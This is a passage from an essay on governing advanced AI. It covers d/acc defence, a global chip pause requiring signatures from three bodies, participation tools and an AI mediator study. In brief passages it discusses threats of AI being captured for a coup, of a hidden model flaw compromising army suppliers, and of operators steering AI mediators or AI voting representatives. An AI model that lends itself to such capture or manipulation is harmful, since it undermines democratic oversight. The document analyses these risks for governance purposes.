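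In the one-variable threshold model, arriving first matters only if the first arrival crosses the threshold before its competitor appears. Whether collective intelligence would do so depends on how strongly it reinforces itself, which someone would have to measure. One could also argue that collective intelligence has already come first, since science, markets and Wikipedia solve problems without a central controller, yet they haven't stopped companies from racing to build AGI. Williams presumably means a stronger form, but then the proposal needs a way to delay AGI until that form exists, which brings back the trap.

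### Defence without a protector

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make central protection less necessary. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that spread power and help defenders more than attackers. He groups them into physical, biological and cyber defence, and defence against false information.

His example is a pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring and analysis of social media caught the two previous threats early, but this time prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Air filters are already widespread, and within a day of scientists sequencing the virus, people can update their pocket testers to recognise it. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies away. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each infected person would normally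 infect four others, and people who follow the advice infect nobody. If 60% follow it, the average falls to 1.6, and the disease still spreads. If air filters also halve the spread, the average falls to 0.8, and the disease dies out without anyone having to track the other 40%.

Buterin argues that the programme fails if any part is left out. If people spread power but neglect defence, they live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as their protector and holding power permanently. If they centralise defence, the central authority itself becomes a danger. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. If they try to stop technology, whoever cheats most will get ahead.

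Easy defence does not favour freedom by itself. A castle protected its lord from his own peasants as well as from other lords, and a dictator with perfect missile defence would have less to fear from abroad. Buterin acknowledges this and says he wants the defence of democratic Switzerland, not that of medieval castles. Whether defence favours freedom depends on who can afford it. Air filters, encryption and secure software are cheap enough for ordinary people to own, while a missile shield would belong to a state. His programme is therefore more convincing for disease and hacking than for war.

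Its other weakness is that there may not be enough time to protect the whole world. Critics told him that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He offers two stopgaps. One is legal liability for users, for the companies that develop or supply AI, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over, which would give them all a reason to secure it. The other is a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them not linked to any military. A signature would work for every chip or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

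The pause button would make it hard for anyone to switch the chips on alone, because all three bodies have to sign. But any one of them could switch everything off. If each body accidentally failed to sign once in 100 weeks, the chance of at least one worldwide stoppage each year would be 79%. At one failure in 1,000 weeks, it would still be 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent most accidental stoppages, but would also let two bodies overrule the third. Buterin admits that both measures are temporary, because a laptop may be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

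### Bargaining power without jobs

Unlike better defences, wider ownership of AI capital might give people influence over a government that no longer needs their work. If machines earned 70% of national income and a public fund owned 20% of them, the fund would receive 14% of national income to share among everybody. A levy on the largest fortunes could help pay for the fund.

But an income does not necessarily give people bargaining power, because a government that pays everyone's income can threaten to stop. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Giving people shares of their own avoids this problem, but they may sell the shares. In 1992 Russia began handing out vouchers that citizens could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their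 vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small number of owners controlled much of the country's industry.

Shares that nobody can sell or confiscate would do better, especially if they carried votes on how the machines operate. The owners could then vote to shut the machines down, which could replace part of the power to strike. But they would still need independent courts to enforce their claims, so ownership can strengthen people who already have a working constitution but can't replace one.

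Countries may find it easier than individuals to keep some leverage. Forethought points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold parts of the supply chain for advanced chips that other countries can't quickly rebuild. They could refuse to supply a country that tried to dominate the rest. MacAskill suggests that America's democratic allies should build more chip factories and data centres to strengthen their position. This would spread power among governments, but not necessarily among their citizens.

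### Do participation tools change decisions?

An open order also needs ways to find out what people want and to notice when a policy is failing. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl have proposed a programme called Plurality, which uses technology to help people cooperate without giving up their differences.

One tool from this circle is *quadratic funding*, which Weyl and Buterin helped to invent. If people give amounts c₁, c₂ and so on to a project, a shared pot tops up the total to

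(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Under quadratic funding, a hundred people who give $1 each raise $10,000 for their project, while one person who gives $100 raises only $100. This rewards broad support over wealth. But a rich donor who can split his $100 among a hundred fake accounts also raises $10,000, so the method depends on reliable identity checks. Buterin reports another criticism, that the method becomes a popularity contest in which projects have to spend their time campaigning.

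The best-known trial of online participation is vTaiwan. In 2014 protesters occupied government buildings in Taiwan for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* reports that the government then invited the activists to create a platform for talking to young people. g0v, a group of volunteer programmers, built vTaiwan in 2015. People first spend weeks or months agreeing on what the problem is, partly with Pol.is, a program in which they post short statements and vote on each other's. Pol.is groups people by how they vote and shows which statements have support across the groups. Officials and interested parties then meet in public, with a live stream and a transcript, before anyone drafts a bill.

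The results were impressive at first. Noveck writes in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that more than 200,000 people helped shape 26 pieces of national legislation. The government adopted most of the recommendations on rules for Uber, according to Hung (2020). For example, taxis no longer had to be yellow, and drivers who found passengers through an app could pick up only those passengers.

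vTaiwan's influence didn't last. Noveck quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped to create it, as saying that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. The government had no duty to adopt its recommendations, so legislators didn't take it seriously. Madrid's platform, Decide Madrid, did worse. Almost half a million people signed up and residents submitted 28,000 proposals, but only one became policy.

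Taiwan's government also runs its own platform, Join, where a proposal with 5,000 supporters earns an official discussion, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation*. Tang credits a later deliberation, held in March, with a law on digital signatures passed that May and a law against online fraud passed that July. But Tang helped to run the process, and the timing doesn't show that the legislature would have acted differently without it. Together, the cases suggest that participation changes laws when officials want it to. A tool that works only with the government's goodwill gives people little protection against a bad government, though it helps a good one to correct its mistakes.

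### An AI mediator

AI might make deliberation easier. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain. In groups of about five, people privately wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used the predicted rankings to choose a winner in a simulated election. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

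| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| AI statements against those of human mediators, in 75 groups | Members preferred the AI's 56% of the time |
| Groups before and after AI mediation | The gap between the larger and smaller side grew by about eight percentage points |
| Groups that only read each other's opinions | No change |
| Weight given to minority opinions, where the minority averaged 29% of the group | 29% in the first statement, 36% after criticism |

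The human mediators were trained volunteers who could earn a bonus, not professionals. In the rounds they won, participants' views also moved closer together, so the method of mediation may matter more than the AI. The AI's advantage is that it can write a statement in seconds.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 people as a representative sample, but most came from an online recruitment site. Only a separate group of 200 represented the British population. They met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023 to discuss nine questions. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

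The groups had no power to decide anything, and people may compromise less when a real law depends on the result. The system also doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group can agree on a well-written but misinformed statement. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that the AI's bias drove the shifts in opinion. But a dishonest operator could choose the draft that suited him from several with similar support, without members noticing anything wrong.

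Later work has added more analysis than evidence. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that researchers have done relatively little to measure how well such tools work, and discuss what it would take to use them in public decisions. They also describe a consultation without an AI mediator that did change a binding rule, in which American patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the system for allocating donated kidneys over 20 years. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics who think a system built to maximise agreement may undermine deliberation, whose purpose is to let people reason together. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* covers research in which some groups were much less willing to take part once AI was involved.

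Attention is another limit. A citizen who spent 15 minutes on each of 300 decisions a year would need 75 hours. A faster mediator doesn't reduce the time people spend reading and writing, so *Habermolt* (2026) explores AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. These representatives could let everyone take part in every decision. But if one company supplied them, whoever controlled it could change millions of votes at once, and people who had stopped following the debates might not notice.

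### Guarding against capture

Forethought proposes several protections against a seizure of power from within. Developers would train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and would limit what even their own senior executives could do with it. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government would oversee it. A plotter with a 10% chance of corrupting any given supplier has a 10% chance of controlling a force that relies on a single supplier. If three suppliers each provide a third of the force and he needs two of them, his chance falls to about 3%. The three must not rely on the same model, or one hidden flaw could compromise them all.

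MacAskill also wants citizens to have very capable AI advisers that help them defend their rights, and people under dictatorships to have communication tools that are hard to censor. The communication tools are among the few proposals aimed mainly at making it easier to return to an open order.

His ideas for slowing down AI show how the conditions conflict. A country with a large lead would have time to stop and test, but the same lead could let it dominate everyone else. He therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, a global project, or a leading country that divides power among several companies. Each of these would act more slowly than a single decision-maker, which is a disadvantage if a rival is close behind.

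The essay contains an argument for putting one person in charge. Suppose a good future requires success at five challenges, each with a 50% chance of going well. If different people handle them independently, the chance that all five go well is only 3%. If one person decides everything and is either right about all five or wrong about all five, the chance is 50%. But this assumes that nobody can correct a mistake. If the separate decision-makers get three independent attempts at each challenge, their chance of succeeding at all five rises to 51%, and with five attempts it is 85%. The case for sharing power therefore depends heavily on surviving failures and learning from them. MacAskill also warns that people who gather power for good purposes may not use it as they now expect.

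### The governance steps of 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the industry's pace, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators on its own and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would match it. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

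Evaluators who work inside a company can see problems long before the public does, so they help detect errors and possibly expose secret plots. How much they help depends on how many companies they cover. If six companies are equally likely to hide a dangerous project, and evaluators would find 80% of such projects in the companies where they work, placing them in two companies would uncover about 27% of the total. Evaluators also need the right to publish what they find and protection from dismissal by the company they are watching.

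Later that month President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord includes more companies than the earlier promises, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In the trap, a promise without a penalty changes the scores only by the embarrassment of breaking it. The accord is even weaker against capture, because an overseer chosen by the president is badly placed to stop a president from misusing AI, and the reported terms give ordinary people no bargaining power.

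Axios reported that the United States and China also agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. If the channel works, each side could learn of the other's dangerous projects sooner, which would make cooperation easier to sustain. But governments choose what to report through it, and those that are cheating will not report their violations.

Binding law is arriving more slowly. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Laws are harder to abandon than promises, and a state legislature or a foreign parliament provides a check the White House doesn't control. But these laws may push companies to move their work elsewhere unless other governments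 adopt similar rules.

### Would permanent openness contradict itself?

A society that forbids its members ever to abandon openness permanently takes one choice away from them. John Stuart Mill considered a similar problem, that of a man who sells himself into slavery. He thought the law should not enforce the sale, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. By the same reasoning, forbidding a majority to abolish elections restricts one generation in order to protect the choices of every later one.

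The argument justifies only a small permanent core, such as regular elections, free speech and the right to organise. Everything else should stay open to change, and Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years, because he thought the earth belonged to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years.

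Expiry dates can also remove protections. Suppose that every law expires after 20 years unless parliament renews it. An emergency surveillance law with a 70% chance of renewal each time has only a 17% chance of surviving a century. A right to vote with a 95% chance of renewal each time still has a 23% chance of being lost over the same century. A sensible constitution would therefore let the government's special powers expire but keep people's rights in force until someone repeals them by a difficult procedure.

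An open order can be an attractor even if it is possible to leave it. A country that sometimes loses its freedom but reliably regains it could spend most of its history free. Guaranteeing that it never loses its freedom would probably require machines that refuse every order to end elections, even from the voters. Those machines would also have to decide what counts as an election, and if they decided badly, nobody could overrule them.

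This could soon matter for the rights of AI systems. If digital beings can vote and multiply quickly, they will soon hold almost all the votes. But if the law permanently excludes them, and their interests turn out to matter as much as ours, the order will be open only to a small minority of those living under it. MacAskill doesn't claim to know the right answer, and he wants any early decision about AI rights to be explicitly temporary. It would be harder to make giving digital beings the vote temporary, because once they were the majority, they would decide whether to renew it.
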